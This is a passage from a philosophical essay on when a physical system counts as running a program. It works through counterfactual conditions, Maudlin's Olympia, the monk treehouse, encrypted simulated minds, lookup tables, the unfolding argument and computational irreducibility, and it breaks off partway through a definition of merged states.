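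We know every entry in the counter's lookup table and everything the computer does with it. Two people can agree on all this and still disagree about whether the counter is running, and a machine that could solve Turing's problem wouldn't help them. Undecidability also arises only when there is no limit on memory or time. We can check any given state map for the four-state counter by hand, but we still have to choose a definition of instantiation.

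## Must the host also match what would have happened?

Suppose someone films the four-state counter as it starts at 0 and receives four steps. The film shows the right states in the right order but, like any recording, would not respond to a "hold" during a replay.

This counts against the film even if nobody pressed "hold", because one run doesn't determine which program is running. The counter's rule has eight entries, one for each combination of four states and two inputs, and the four steps of the run use only the four entries for the other input. Each of the four "hold" entries could lead to any of the four states, so 4⁴ = 256 different programs produce the same run from the same inputs. If matching one run were enough, the film would instantiate all of them.

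Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a finite period every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a machine executing a program on a given input. If matching that sequence were enough, a rock would instantiate the program too. Chalmers had answered Putnam by asking what the rock would do in other circumstances. Bishop thinks such facts can't make the difference between the rock and the machine, and concludes that no functional account will ever explain feelings and visual experiences.

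### The condition

The counterfactual condition requires the host to match the target in cases that never occurred. We first fix an encoding, a state map and the moments at which to apply the map. The host then meets the condition if, for every starting state s of the target and every series of inputs,

- if somebody had started the host in the state that encodes s and given it the encoded inputs, the map would have produced the target's run from s on those inputs.

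A stricter version also covers changes in the middle of a run. It requires that if somebody had switched the host to a state that stands for the target's state s, the host would have continued as the target does from s. The homomorphism definition includes both versions, because its equation applies to every host state and every input. The film satisfies the definition only if we restrict the equation to the actual run.

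A host can respond correctly to a changed state without responding to a changed input. For example, a device might ignore its inputs and perform a fixed list of operations: add 1, add 1, do nothing, add 1. Starting from 0, it goes through the same states as the counter would on the inputs step, step, hold, step. It calculates each state from the one before, so if someone changes its state from 1 to 2 after the first operation, it continues with 3, 3, 0, just as the counter would on the remaining inputs.

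| Device | Matches the actual run | Would match on other inputs | Would match after a change of state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed list of operations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second counter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The condition isn't sufficient for instantiation, since the program that only keeps a log meets it under a map that does all the computing. Whether the condition is necessary is more controversial.

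### Olympia

The main worry, which *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) takes from the philosopher Colin Klein, is that computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), Maudlin turned this worry into an argument that three claims can't all be true.

- Running a certain program on a certain input is enough to produce a given experience, such as a toothache.
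- Anything that has the experience must be performing a nontrivial computation.
- An experience depends only on the physical activity going on at the time, so an object that has no effect on a system can't change what the system experiences.

Maudlin asks, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?" He builds it in five steps.

1. Start with Klara, a clockwork machine that runs the toothache program. Klara stores data in water troughs, where a full trough means 1 and an empty one means 0. A moving head reads the troughs and fills or empties them.
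2. Rearrange the troughs so that they lie in the order in which the head visits them on one particular run. If the head visits a trough twice, put a second trough at the later position and connect the two with a pipe, so that they always have the same level.
3. Build an arm that travels along the row from left to right. It carries a hose that fills some troughs, and it knocks out the plugs of others. Rods and barriers, set in advance, ensure that it makes exactly the changes Klara would make. The arm never reads the troughs.
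4. For each step of the run, add a spare copy of Klara in the state that the machine should have reached by then. A wooden block between the gears stops each copy from moving.
5. Put a float in each trough and latch it at the level expected on this run. The arm releases the latch as it passes. If the water is at another level, the float moves and pulls a chain, which removes the block from the spare Klara for that step. The spare takes over and the arm stops. One further spare takes over if the arm reaches the end.

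The finished machine is called Olympia, after the automaton in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*. We can build a small Olympia for the counter from five spare counters and a film of the run for the inputs step, step, hold, step.

| Input | Expected | Film then shows | Spare counter waiting at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | step | 1 | 0 |
| Second | step | 2 | 1 |
| Third | hold | 2 | 2 |
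| Fourth | step | 3 | 2 |
| Any later input | (film over) | (nothing) | 3 |

If the third input is a "step" after all, the third spare starts from 2, moves to 3 and handles every later input. The film and the spares together therefore give the right run for any series of inputs, but no spare moves when the inputs are the expected ones.

Maudlin's Olympia likewise meets the counterfactual condition, so by the first claim it has a toothache on the expected run. Without the spares, the arm only makes a fixed series of movements, so by the second claim it has no toothache. But the physical activity is the same in both cases, so by the third claim either both machines have a toothache or neither does.

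Two variations sharpen the conflict. In one, somebody hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each spare, without touching them. A spare would now jam as soon as it started, so Olympia no longer meets the condition. In the other, the chains slowly rust until they would break if a float pulled them. Nothing else in the machine changes when the chains become that weak, but the toothache should suddenly stop.

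Maudlin also considers two periods in which recordings of every neuron firing in a person's brain are identical. Between the two periods, a connection that played no part in either one breaks. A functionalist who accepts the condition would have to allow that the person might have been conscious during the first period and unconscious during the second.

Klein (2019) points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that this argument doesn't need the claim that every complex object runs every program. Maudlin assumes that suitable counterfactual requirements have already excluded the rock, so Olympia is a problem even for someone who has an answer to Putnam.

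### Does the difference count as physical activity?

A functionalist could reply that Olympia's activity does change when someone adds the pieces of metal, because the machine would now behave differently. Maudlin answers with a pinball table. If we removed pins that the ball never comes near, the table would respond differently to another shot, but this ball would follow the same path for the same reasons. It would be odd to say that its motion had become a different physical process.

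*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) gives a reason to think that structure matters as well as activity. It describes a grid of electronic switches, each of which responds to its neighbours. The switches lie in a heap, tangled up with wires that carry unrelated signals. Watching the switches go on and off would reveal little about which program they are running, because only the wiring determines which switches are neighbours. This is a good reason to look beyond the switches, but many of the wires carry signals during the run, so it doesn't follow that a wire that never carries one could determine whether there is a toothache.

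### Is Olympia computing?

*The Causal History of Computational Activity* (Barnes 1991) argues that computation requires the input to be an active cause of what the machine does, and that Olympia fails this condition. Klara's head moves as it does because of the water it finds, whereas Olympia's arm makes movements somebody set up in advance. This fits the natural reason for dismissing the film.

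The requirement is hard to apply when an input is the absence of an event. We could build a counter in which a "step" is a pulse of current and a "hold" is a moment without one. The missing pulse doesn't push anything, but the machine is surely counting. If the missing pulse is a cause because a pulse would have changed the state, then the water in Olympia's troughs is also a cause, because a different level would have moved a float. Barnes's reply needs a meaning of "active" that distinguishes the missing pulse from the water.

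*The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) reports a related objection by Klein. Klein argues that Olympia is a special case of an oracle machine, a computer that can consult a source of ready-made answers. Olympia's rods and barriers hold the answers from an earlier computation. Klein doubts that this is the sort of computation consciousness might depend on.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* tries to exclude both the film and Olympia with one requirement, that the counterfactual structure be "load-bearing". The film has too little of this structure, and in Olympia the inactive machinery carries it. Maudlin similarly suggests that running a program may still be necessary for having a mind, as long as the physical activity itself directly supports the facts about what the system would have done.

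But ordinary computers also have idle parts. The instructions for ending a game of Tetris do nothing until the pieces reach the top of the screen. If we ignored everything that depends on idle instructions, hardly any computer would be running the program we think it is. A functionalist could point out that the processor running the rest of the game would also carry out these instructions, while Olympia's arm would pass the work to another machine. That seems a real difference, although a computer with several processors may also pass work from one to another.

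### Does the computation need the spares?

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, argues instead that the spares aren't needed. On his account, computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that implements it. A system can therefore implement a program running on some inputs but not on all of them.

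Suppose the counter's "hold" button is broken but nobody presses it. The wheel still turns from 1 to 2 because of how it is made, and this is enough for an episode of counting. Similarly, a computer can play a game of Tetris even if the program has a bug in an instruction that the game never reaches. If Klein is right, the pieces of metal and the rusty chains make no difference, because they affect only machinery that the episode didn't need.

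This reply seems the most promising. Its drawback is that a counter that works only for steps is an equally good partial version of all 256 programs with the same "step" entries. Klein could accept this if an experience depends only on the transitions that take place during it. He could probably still exclude the film, since no frame has a disposition to produce the next one. The fixed list of operations is harder to exclude, because it calculates each state from the last. A person simulated this way might have experiences on Klein's account, even though no new input could affect them.

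Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, gives up more of the counterfactual condition. Hardcastle imagines a water-powered machine that multiplies numbers but only ever receives pairs that include zero. It only empties tanks, as a machine that always answered zero would. The parts that would handle other numbers are idle, but without them we could not say that the machine is running a multiplication program. Hardcastle says that Maudlin's reasoning would make a computational theory of multiplication impossible, which is absurd.

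Hardcastle concludes that a particular calculation depends only on what happens at the time, whereas running a program also depends on what the machine would have done. On this view, Olympia's arm can have the experience without being a conscious system. If the wind blew the leaves in a garden into an arrangement matching somebody's brain state, the leaves would briefly have that person's experience.

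Hardcastle keeps Maudlin's third claim only by dropping the second and letting an experience occur without the right program. It is hard to see how someone who accepts the leaves can exclude the rock. The comparison with multiplication is also imperfect. Once we know everything the water machine did and would have done, it doesn't much matter whether we say that it multiplied or only emptied tanks, but whether something had a toothache at 12:05 doesn't seem to be a matter of wording.

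*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* takes a position between the two. Suppose a machine has lost its spares but still checks at every step whether it has left the expected course. The paper says this machine runs a different computation from the original, but that this computation may be enough for consciousness. It also says that a machine that displays the right activity without checking runs no computation of interest. On this view, the floats might matter even after the chains have rusted, because they would still move if the water were at the wrong level. But then latching the floats permanently might end the toothache, even though they don't move during the expected run.

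### Matching every local change

A condition about what would have happened must also specify which changes to consider. *Monk Treehouse* (2018), a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, examines a definition that requires a match for every small change to the target.

The post has two purposes. First, an agent that wants to predict the consequences of its choices may need to find copies of its own decision procedure in the world, since the copies will choose as it does. Second, someone with a mathematical description of an AI system may want to prove whether it could contain other agents, and whether those agents' aims would agree with the aims of the system and its builders.

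The definition compares causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* defines them precisely for programs, using interventions that rewrite a program so that certain variables keep chosen values throughout the run. An arrow runs from X to Y if two interventions that fix every variable except Y, and differ only in the value of X, give different final values of Y. In the two-switch program, "carry" changes the left switch only if the right one is off, so an arrow runs from the right switch to the left one, but none runs from left to right.

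Icard also shows that intervening to make something happen can change the outcome, even if it would have happened anyway. In one example, two neighbours, Bea and Cam, both set off to help Alf because each looks first and sees that the other hasn't left. If we intervene so that Bea is already on her way when Cam looks, Cam stays at home.

In *Monk Treehouse*, the target program is a Turing machine. It has a causal graph, with local changes that move its head, change its state, or change a symbol anywhere on its tape, at any step. The world also has a causal graph, with local changes such as removing some atoms. A part of the world simulates the program if a map between the two graphs represents all of the program's local changes correctly. One variable in the program may correspond to several in the world, and one value to several physical states, such as a range of voltages that all mean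 0.

The post presents this definition as a straw man and mentions two flaws. First, nearly all causal influence in a Turing machine passes through the head, and there is no reason a simulation should share this feature. Second, a sufficiently large and varied graph will contain the right pattern somewhere. The post then supposes that somebody has fixed such problems and raises a further objection.

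### The treehouse

An order of monks in a huge treehouse is devoted to running a program. They compute by moving ceremonial stones so heavy that moving one could bring the house down. So they run a second program with other stones on the opposite side, and they have proved that the two sides will always balance.

For a small version, suppose the program is the counter that moves by itself. The monks on the left show its state with up to three equal stones. The monks on the right have a small stone that weighs the same as one of these, and a large stone that weighs twice as much. At each step they add the small stone if it is absent and remove it if it is present. Whenever they remove the small stone, they also add the large one if it is absent or remove it if it is present. The weight on each side goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, so the house stays level.

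When the weight on each side is 1, a visitor adds a stone on the left to test whether the monks would go from 2 to 3, and the house tips over. The visitor could hide an equal weight on the right at the same moment, but this works only for one more step.

| Time | Left side | Right side | Hidden weight on the right | Treehouse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just after the change | 2 | 1 | 1 | Level |
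| One step later | 3 | 2 | 1 | Level |
| Two steps later | 0 | 3 | 1 | Falls |

In a case this small, the visitor could instead rearrange the right-hand stones to show 2. But the monks in the post have proved only that two different programs balance on their planned runs, and the second program might lack a suitable state for some changes to the first. So the treehouse fails the definition, even though the monks are plainly running the program.

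### The computer from thin air

We could let the map pair each altered stone with a world in which a strong support also appears under the floor, so the monks could carry on.

But if the altered cases can contain objects that the actual world lacks, an empty patch of air can count as a computer. The map pairs each change to the counter with a world in which a working counter appears in the air, already in the altered state. On the actual run, the air only has to last long enough for its successive moments to be labelled, as Putnam labelled the rock's. The post considers this even worse than the usual triviality problem, because Olympia's spares at least exist, while the computer in the air exists only in the altered cases.

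The post's remedy is to require that a state mean the same thing in the actual case and in the altered ones. This excludes the air, but it may exclude the treehouse too. To argue that the monks are running the program, it is natural to imagine them using light tokens instead of stones, but the post considers this almost as big a change as conjuring up a computer.

The cases do seem to differ, because the monks who do the work with the stones would also do it with the tokens, whereas nothing in the air does any work until the computer appears. To use this difference in a definition, we would have to say which features may change, such as the weight of the stones, and which must stay the same, such as the rule the monks follow, but we can't determine this from the causal graphs.

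### Monks who check each other

Even with light tokens, the monks would keep records and check every move. If a visitor moved a token, the monks would move it back. If the visitor also changed one monk's belief about where the token belonged, the others would find contradictions in their mathematics, lose faith and abandon the calculation.

Many computers have error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits and uses them to restore a bit that accidentally flips. If we required every small change to have the effect it would have in the target, a computer with this memory would fail to instantiate its programs, even though it runs them more reliably than one without it.

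Philosophers had similar problems defining dispositions, such as fragility, by what an object would do. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, distinguishes finks from antidotes. When something triggers a disposition, a fink destroys the structure behind it, as the visitor's stone destroys the treehouse. An antidote interferes between the trigger and its effect, like a monk who puts a token back. In both cases the object may have had the disposition all along. This favours accounts like Klein's, which rely on the dispositions of the parts, over a simple test of what would happen if somebody interfered. But such accounts must still specify which dispositions the monks and their stones need.

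*Monk Treehouse* suggests changing every calculation of a stone's position at once, including the monks' calculations before the move and their checks afterwards. To find one simulation of a program, we might then have to find nearly all of them, or at least all that could interact. This suits an agent looking for copies of its own decision procedure, since it wants to find them all anyway, but it is awkward for a definition because we would have to recognize the other calculations before we could test any of them.

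We could avoid this circle by testing every possible set of places in the treehouse to see whether changing the whole set at once gives a match. But 100 places form about 10³⁰ sets, and the more sets we allow, the more likely one is to match by accident.

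## Can a program get the answer without running the other program?

A program that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 in a loop keeps a running total, which goes 1, 3, 6, 10 and reaches 5,050 after 100 additions. Another program multiplies 100 by 101 to get 10,100, then halves that to get 5,050. It never holds any of the loop's earlier totals, so it predicts the loop's answer without running the loop. *How to formalize the notion that a computation implicitly contains another one?* gives a version of this example in which the loop runs on the Elektronika.

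The formula exists because somebody noticed a pattern in the totals. A general emulator must work for every program for the machine, including programs that nobody has studied. The post's writer suspects that such an emulator has to perform the original computer's calculations, and calls this the hypothesis that "every emulator is unsurprising".

The hypothesis matters to functionalists. If a step-by-step simulation contains a person who looks out of a window and sees a blue sky, we can point to the step when this happens and to the processor simulating the person's brain. With a surprising algorithm, there might be no such step. But the writer has not managed to state the hypothesis precisely for ordinary computers, and an earlier version of the post contained a flawed attempt for quantum computers.

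### Predicting a breakfast

In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) try to make a similar idea precise. They imagine a cook called John Smith who sometimes remembers his late Canadian wife in the morning and then makes an omelette with maple syrup. Suppose we scan his apartment the night before and simulate it on a computer locked in a safe. The simulation might finish before breakfast or long afterwards. They argue that, regardless of when it finishes, whether John chose freely depends on whether the simulation contains something that corresponds to his memory of his wife or gets to the omelette by an unrelated route.

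One conjecture is that a universal machine can reproduce the outputs of most Turing machines only by simulating them step by step. A standard textbook universal machine works this way. Like the Elektronika emulator, it keeps a record of the target's memory and updates it one instruction at a time, so a simple map from that record gives the target's state.

The conjecture can't hold for every target. Suppose a program finds a very large prime number, discards it and stops without printing anything. Someone could modify a universal machine so that it recognizes this program's description and stops at once. Adding unused states to the program gives infinitely many variants for which the machine could take the same shortcut. Krumm and Müller therefore weaken the conjecture, so that each universal machine has to simulate only a "sufficiently diverse" set of programs step by step. They could not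 settle this version either.

### Steps in another order

Some programs seem to contain the target's steps but don't meet a simple definition of instantiation. Suppose the target consists of two counters that never affect each other. A host could run the left counter for ten steps before starting the right one. Each counter goes through all its states, and the host calculates each state from the one before. But the host never holds both counters' fifth states at the same moment, so no state map applied to a single moment can reliably give the target's fifth state.

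It seems reasonable to count this host as running both counters, but then we have to let the map collect parts of a state from different moments. The qudent post mentions a harder version, in which the host performs the intermediate steps at random times. The more freely we let a map collect parts, the easier it is to construct one that attributes a run to a host that never ran the program.

A host can also turn a computation into a logic puzzle. Suppose the counter that moves by itself starts at 2, and the host must find where it will be after three moves. The puzzle has three unknown states, and each must follow from the one before. Of the 4³ = 64 ways to fill them in, only 3, 0, 1 obeys the rule, so a program that tries all 64 will find the answer. Computer scientists can translate any computation of limited length into a puzzle of this general type.

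The solution contains every state of the run. To check it, the search applies the counter's rule to 2, 3 and 0 and compares the results with 3, 0 and 1, so it does more of the counter's work than it may seem to. However, the program may fill in the last state before the first, and the qudent post accepts that such methods can reverse the order of a program's conclusions. The program also writes down 63 histories that never happened. These are more like films than runs, since the program guesses their states instead of calculating each from the one before.

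### Steps in code

Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that keeps an encoded record of the target's working tape. It encodes each bit by combining it with another bit that takes exponentially long to compute. For each step, the machine decodes only the cell it is about to use, carries out the step, encodes the cell again and erases its intermediate work. Every step of the target therefore takes place on uncoded symbols, but almost all of the record is unreadable at any moment.

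This is a problem for the proposal to allow only maps that do little computing. A map that reads the record at one moment has to decode every cell, which may take far more work than the target program does. The proposal would therefore exclude a machine that does everything a textbook universal machine does, with some coding added. Krumm and Müller's argument is informal and rests on three assumptions they haven't proved. It also assumes that the map reads only one moment at a time. An observer who watched the whole run could copy each symbol just before the machine encoded it, without ever having to decode it.

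A limit on computing can also be too loose. Suppose we let the map take time proportional to the length of the host's tape, about the minimum needed to read it. Krumm and Müller consider a clock machine that ignores its input and adds one mark to its tape at every step. As with the log of inputs, the map can run the target itself, one step per mark. This stays within the limit, so the clock counts as running every program. Aaronson's limit excludes the clock because it compares the map's work with the program's own, but it still excludes the coded machine.

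Krumm and Müller suggest looking at structure instead of difficulty. Nearly identical states of the target should correspond to nearly identical states of the host. The clock fails this test because target states that differ in only a few bits may be a very large number of marks apart. The coded machine seems to pass, since changing one bit of the target's working tape changes one bit of the code.

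### Computing on data that nobody can read

The coded machine has to decode a symbol before using it, but with homomorphic encryption, a computer works on the encrypted data without decoding it. For example, let "step" be 1 and "hold" be 0, so that the counter adds each input to its state. A customer wants a worker to run the counter from state 2 on the inputs step, hold, step, without telling the worker the state or the inputs.

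The customer picks a secret number for the starting state and one for each input, here 3, 2, 1 and 3, and adds each one to the matching value. Counting wraps from 3 back to 0, so the starting state becomes 1 and the inputs become 3, 1 and 0. The worker adds these up. To find the true state, the customer subtracts the total of the secret numbers used so far.

| | Number the worker adds | Worker's result | Total of the secret numbers | True state |
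| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Step | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Hold | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This method works only for addition. Fully homomorphic encryption allows both addition and multiplication, which are enough to build any logic circuit. For example, multiplying two bits gives AND. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a mailing-list post, applies this to a brain simulation. Someone converts the simulation into additions and multiplications, replaces each with its encrypted version, and sends an encrypted brain state to another person. That person can compute a year of the brain's activity and return the result without being able to read any of it.

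Encryption of this kind preserves a great deal. Each gate in the original circuit has a counterpart in the encrypted one, and the counterparts are connected in the same way. Only the values are hidden. Somebody with the key can also read the result cheaply, because decrypting takes the same amount of work however long the computation was. (The customer in the example has to add up as many secret numbers as the counter has inputs, which is as much work as running the counter.)

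Reading the result without the key is believed to be impractically slow. If a definition requires the map to be easy to compute, whether an encrypted program passes therefore depends on whether the map may include the key. A map is a mathematical rule, so one containing the right key exists even if nobody knows the key. The encrypted program therefore counts as running if the definition requires only that an easily computed map exists. If somebody must also be able to find that map, a program could stop counting as running because a person forgot the key. The first definition fits better with the requirement that whether a program is running shouldn't depend on an observer.

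Wolpert imagines people who simulate a universe in encrypted form and then lose the key. The simulation remains accurate, but they can read it only with a huge amount of computation. The laws that govern the inhabitants look like random noise to the people outside, and Wolpert suggests that the laws of our own universe might be noise in this sense. Calling them noise is a little misleading because, as he points out, a short program can generate a sequence that looks random. The outsiders only lack a way to recognize the pattern.

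### Losing the key

*Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (jessicata, 2025) argues step by step that it doesn't matter to the inhabitants whether the key exists. Its author, Jessica Taylor, credits the original thought experiment to Aaronson and assumes that an ordinary computer can be conscious.

1. Encrypt the computation but keep the key beside the computer. The encryption is then only another layer of software, like a virtual machine, so the computation is still conscious.
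2. Move the key one centimetre away. This makes no difference, and neither does moving it another centimetre, until it is a light year away.
3. Destroy the key. The computation can't depend on an event a light year away, so it is still conscious.

The same argument applies if we replace "conscious" with "running the program". Step 2 resembles the reasoning that turned merge sort into insertion sort by small changes, but it is stronger because the computer does exactly the same thing wherever the key is. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on adding up many small differences.

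Step 3 is harder to defend for the encrypted counter. The worker's results were 1, 0, 1 and 1. Without the secret numbers, these results fit any starting state and any three inputs, so once the customer forgets the secret numbers, nothing about the worker determines which run took place. Either the run depended on the customer all along, or the worker was only adding 3, 1 and 0. Practical schemes generally avoid this problem because their keys are much shorter than the data they protect, and wrong keys produce nonsense. The encrypted data then has only one right reading, although finding it without the key may take longer than the age of the universe. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified form of fully homomorphic encryption to argue that no algorithm can generate the experiences of a particular human being. If the argument needs encrypted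 data to have several equally good readings, as the title suggests, it works better for the counter than for practical schemes.

Jessicata infers from the existence of encrypted minds that someone who knew the complete physical state of the universe might still be unable to work out, in any reasonable time, what a mind in it believed. She thinks this leaves three options: facts about minds may be hard to compute even from everything that is real, reality may have more computing power than physics does, or reality may contain information that physics leaves out. The reader J Bostock found the first option the most intuitive and saw no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should make its contents easy to compute. That seems right, because the physical state can completely determine a fact that is very hard to work out.

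### Answers prepared in advance

A lookup table avoids calculation, but its size roughly doubles with each additional input. The counter's table for ten inputs has 2,046 entries, one for each possible series of one to ten inputs (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024). For 300 inputs, it would need 2³⁰¹ − 2 entries, or about 4 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

In the early 1980s, Ned Block described a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line. Block concluded that such a machine has no intelligence, even though it could talk like an intelligent person, because the programmers have done all the thinking.

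Definitions based on maps have trouble excluding the table. If the host contains both a log of its inputs and the table, the map only has to find the right entry instead of computing the state, and this takes little work. The host then gives the right state for every series of up to ten inputs, including those that never occur. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* acknowledges that definitions based only on inputs and outputs can't distinguish the table from the original program either.

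In the table, no state depends on another. If someone changes the counter's state from 1 to 2, all its later states change too, but changing an entry in the table from 1 to 2 leaves every other entry the same.

One reply is that whoever filled the table ran the program. The obvious way to fill the counter's table is to start with the shortest series and work out each entry by applying the counter's rule once to the entry for the series one input shorter. This takes 2,046 steps and covers all 1,024 runs of ten inputs. If the target were a simulated person, the people filling the table would have simulated every life the person might have led in that time. Anyone who talked to the machine later would be consulting records of a computation that had already happened.

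This is a good reply to the claim that a table can predict what a program does without anyone running the program, but it leaves open whether the table runs the program. A table filled correctly by chance would be physically identical to one filled by calculation. Chance could produce such a table for the counter, though only about once in 10¹²³² attempts. If running a program depends only on what is happening now, either both tables run it or neither does, and the reply gives no reason to think that either does.

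### Networks without feedback

Some networks fall between a table and an ordinary program. They calculate, but never send a result back to an earlier part. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues used these networks in the unfolding argument against theories that tie consciousness to a system's causal structure. The main target is integrated information theory. In that theory, a quantity called Φ (phi) measures how far a system's parts form a single whole, and a system with zero Φ isn't conscious.

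*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains that any conscious system with feedback and positive Φ has a counterpart without feedback that gives the same outputs and has zero Φ. Integrated information theory counts only the system with feedback as conscious, but no test of the two systems' behaviour could show that the theory is right. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), researchers have since challenged the argument's premises on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds.

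Whether the counterpart runs the same program depends on how we remove the feedback. Suppose the counter is a single adder that sends each result back to itself. To unfold it for ten inputs, we put ten adders in a row and have each send its result to the next. Every state still occurs and still depends on the one before, but in a different place, so it is natural to say the row of adders runs the counter. For 300 inputs, the row needs 300 adders, while the table needs 4 × 10⁹⁰ entries.

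Another method, Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, splits a machine into simpler parts that influence each other in only one direction. The two-switch version of the counter already has this form and preserves the run.

But the unfolding argument requires only that the outputs match. *Consciousness* (2014) notes that a network without feedback can approximate the outputs of any network with feedback, up to some maximum number of steps, but generally needs many more nodes. Such a network might have no part that corresponds to the original's intermediate states. At the extreme, it could be a lookup table, with one node for each possible series of inputs.

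Recurrent processing is another proposed basis of consciousness. Some researchers accept it as compatible with computational functionalism if the recurrence is in the algorithm rather than the wiring. The row of adders plausibly has this kind of recurrence, since it repeatedly applies the same operation to its own earlier results.

### What can a compiler leave out?

In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, the computer scientist John Regehr asks how far a programmer can speed up a simulation before its inhabitants disappear. He uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on their neighbours. Life can carry out any computation, so if any program can simulate a self-aware creature, some pattern in Life can too.

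A compiler might skip large empty areas of the grid. Regehr says the inhabitants couldn't notice, because a correct compiler doesn't affect the computation. But compilers usually count as correct if they preserve what is visible from outside, such as the data a program writes to a screen or disk. If the program outputs nothing about the inhabitants, a correct compiler may delete them along with the rest of the simulation. Regehr mentions that we may need programming languages that treat self-awareness as an effect compilers must not remove.

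Hashlife is a much faster method for running Life. Influences in Life spread by at most one cell per step, so the contents of an 8 by 8 square determine its central 4 by 4 square two steps later, whatever surrounds it. Hashlife stores results like this for squares of many sizes and reuses them whenever the same pattern appears, instead of computing them again. Different parts of the grid can be at different time steps, and a large area may advance many steps at once.

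Regehr thinks Hashlife differs only in degree from a program that replaces a simulated universe's starting state with its final state, in cases where we can prove how the universe ends. This seems to overlook a difference between them. The first time a pattern appears, Hashlife has to compute what it becomes, though it may use stored results for the smaller patterns inside it. Hashlife would therefore calculate at least some moments of a simulated person's life from earlier ones, while a program that jumps straight to a dead universe calculates nothing about anyone who lived in it. It is still unclear whether Hashlife runs a creature's day when that whole day exactly repeats an earlier one, because Hashlife only looks up the second day.

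The problem with Time Warp is that it adds steps rather than skipping them. It divides a simulation among several processors and lets each run ahead without waiting for the others. If a message then arrives that should have affected an earlier moment, the processor goes back to that moment and starts again. The final answer is always the same as if the processors had waited. But an inhabitant of the simulation might suffer a painful injury twice, or die and then be restored when a late message undoes the death. Unlike the wrong guesses in the logic puzzle, the abandoned histories are real computations, in which each state follows from the last. So a host that uses Time Warp runs the target program and also parts of histories that the target never has.

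Regehr doesn't offer a rule for deciding which of these methods preserve the inhabitants. He suspects something is wrong with the idea of simulating self-aware beings, and prefers the view that every universe mathematics can describe already exists, so running a simulation makes no difference to anybody in it. One reader objected that this view doesn't tell us whether a particular simulation is self-aware.

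### Do the theorems rule out shortcuts?

The relevant theorems prove less than another of Regehr's readers claimed. The reader wrote that mathematicians had already settled the matter, since in some systems nobody can find a later state without working through the steps before it.

The time hierarchy theorem shows that computers can solve more problems if they have somewhat more time. For example, some problems with an input of size n take more than n² steps but no more than about n² log² n. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) uses the theorem to show that no one can speed up a universal machine by much more than a logarithmic factor for every program at once. A general emulator therefore can't be much faster than all the programs it emulates, though it could be much faster for particular ones, as Hashlife is for many patterns. The theorem also doesn't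 restrict how the emulator works, as the qudent post notes, so an emulator might take just as long as the original while doing something completely different.

Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after n steps is to go through all the states before it. His main examples are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Computing row 1,000 from a single black cell, one row at a time, takes about a million cell updates. Under rule 158 in Wolfram's numbering, the rows follow a simple repeating pattern, so we can write down the 2,001 cells of row 1,000 directly. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 30.

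Taken literally, the definition is too strict. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that a program could go through slightly altered versions of all the states and correct only the last one, avoiding the exact states without finding a real shortcut. Requiring only that no program be faster is too weak, because a program might take just as long without going through the earlier states, as *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) also notes.

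Zwirn and Delahaye therefore call a system irreducible if every program that gives its state for all n must produce, along the way, data from which one fixed procedure can quickly recover each earlier state. "Quickly" means in much less time than the system takes, on average, for one step. They prove that no program can predict such a system faster than an efficient simulation of it. This result comes close to the hypothesis about emulators, but it covers only one target at a time. They haven't proved that any particular system is irreducible, though their candidates include rule 30 and the sequence of primes.

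The definition may also be too demanding. It applies even to slow programs, and someone could write one that keeps its intermediate results in a code that takes a long time to break. Krumm and Müller note that Zwirn and Delahaye's time limit resembles the one that failed for their own conjecture.

Irreducibility also depends on what we want to predict. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of air in a room. The paths of the molecules are chaotic, but a simple law relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature. We can use this law without simulating the molecules. Similarly, somebody might predict from John's habits that he will make an omelette, without representing any of his thoughts on the way to the kitchen.

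All these results concern programs that have to work for an unlimited range of cases. Zwirn and Delahaye observe that the fastest program for a single result just prints it. A program that prints "omelette" may be right about John's breakfast tomorrow, and someone could write it tonight without contradicting any of the theorems. The theorems also don't show that simulating John is the only way to find out what the program should print.

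## Which proposed definitions come closest?

When a definition relies on a state map, somebody has to choose the map, and the definition must exclude bad choices. *Canonical Functionalism* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) removes this choice by deriving the target's states from the host's own behaviour. It merges any two host states that would behave alike whatever happened next.

Ryota Kanai works at Araya, a company in Tokyo, and Shuqin Ma is a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai. They respond to the objection that consciousness can't be based on computation because computation depends on an observer's labels.

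### Merging states

Suppose a host receives inputs and shows an output in each of its states. Let b(x, w) be the output that it shows if it starts in state x and then receives the series of inputs w. Two states x and y are equivalent if

b(x, w) = b(y, w), for every series of inputs w.

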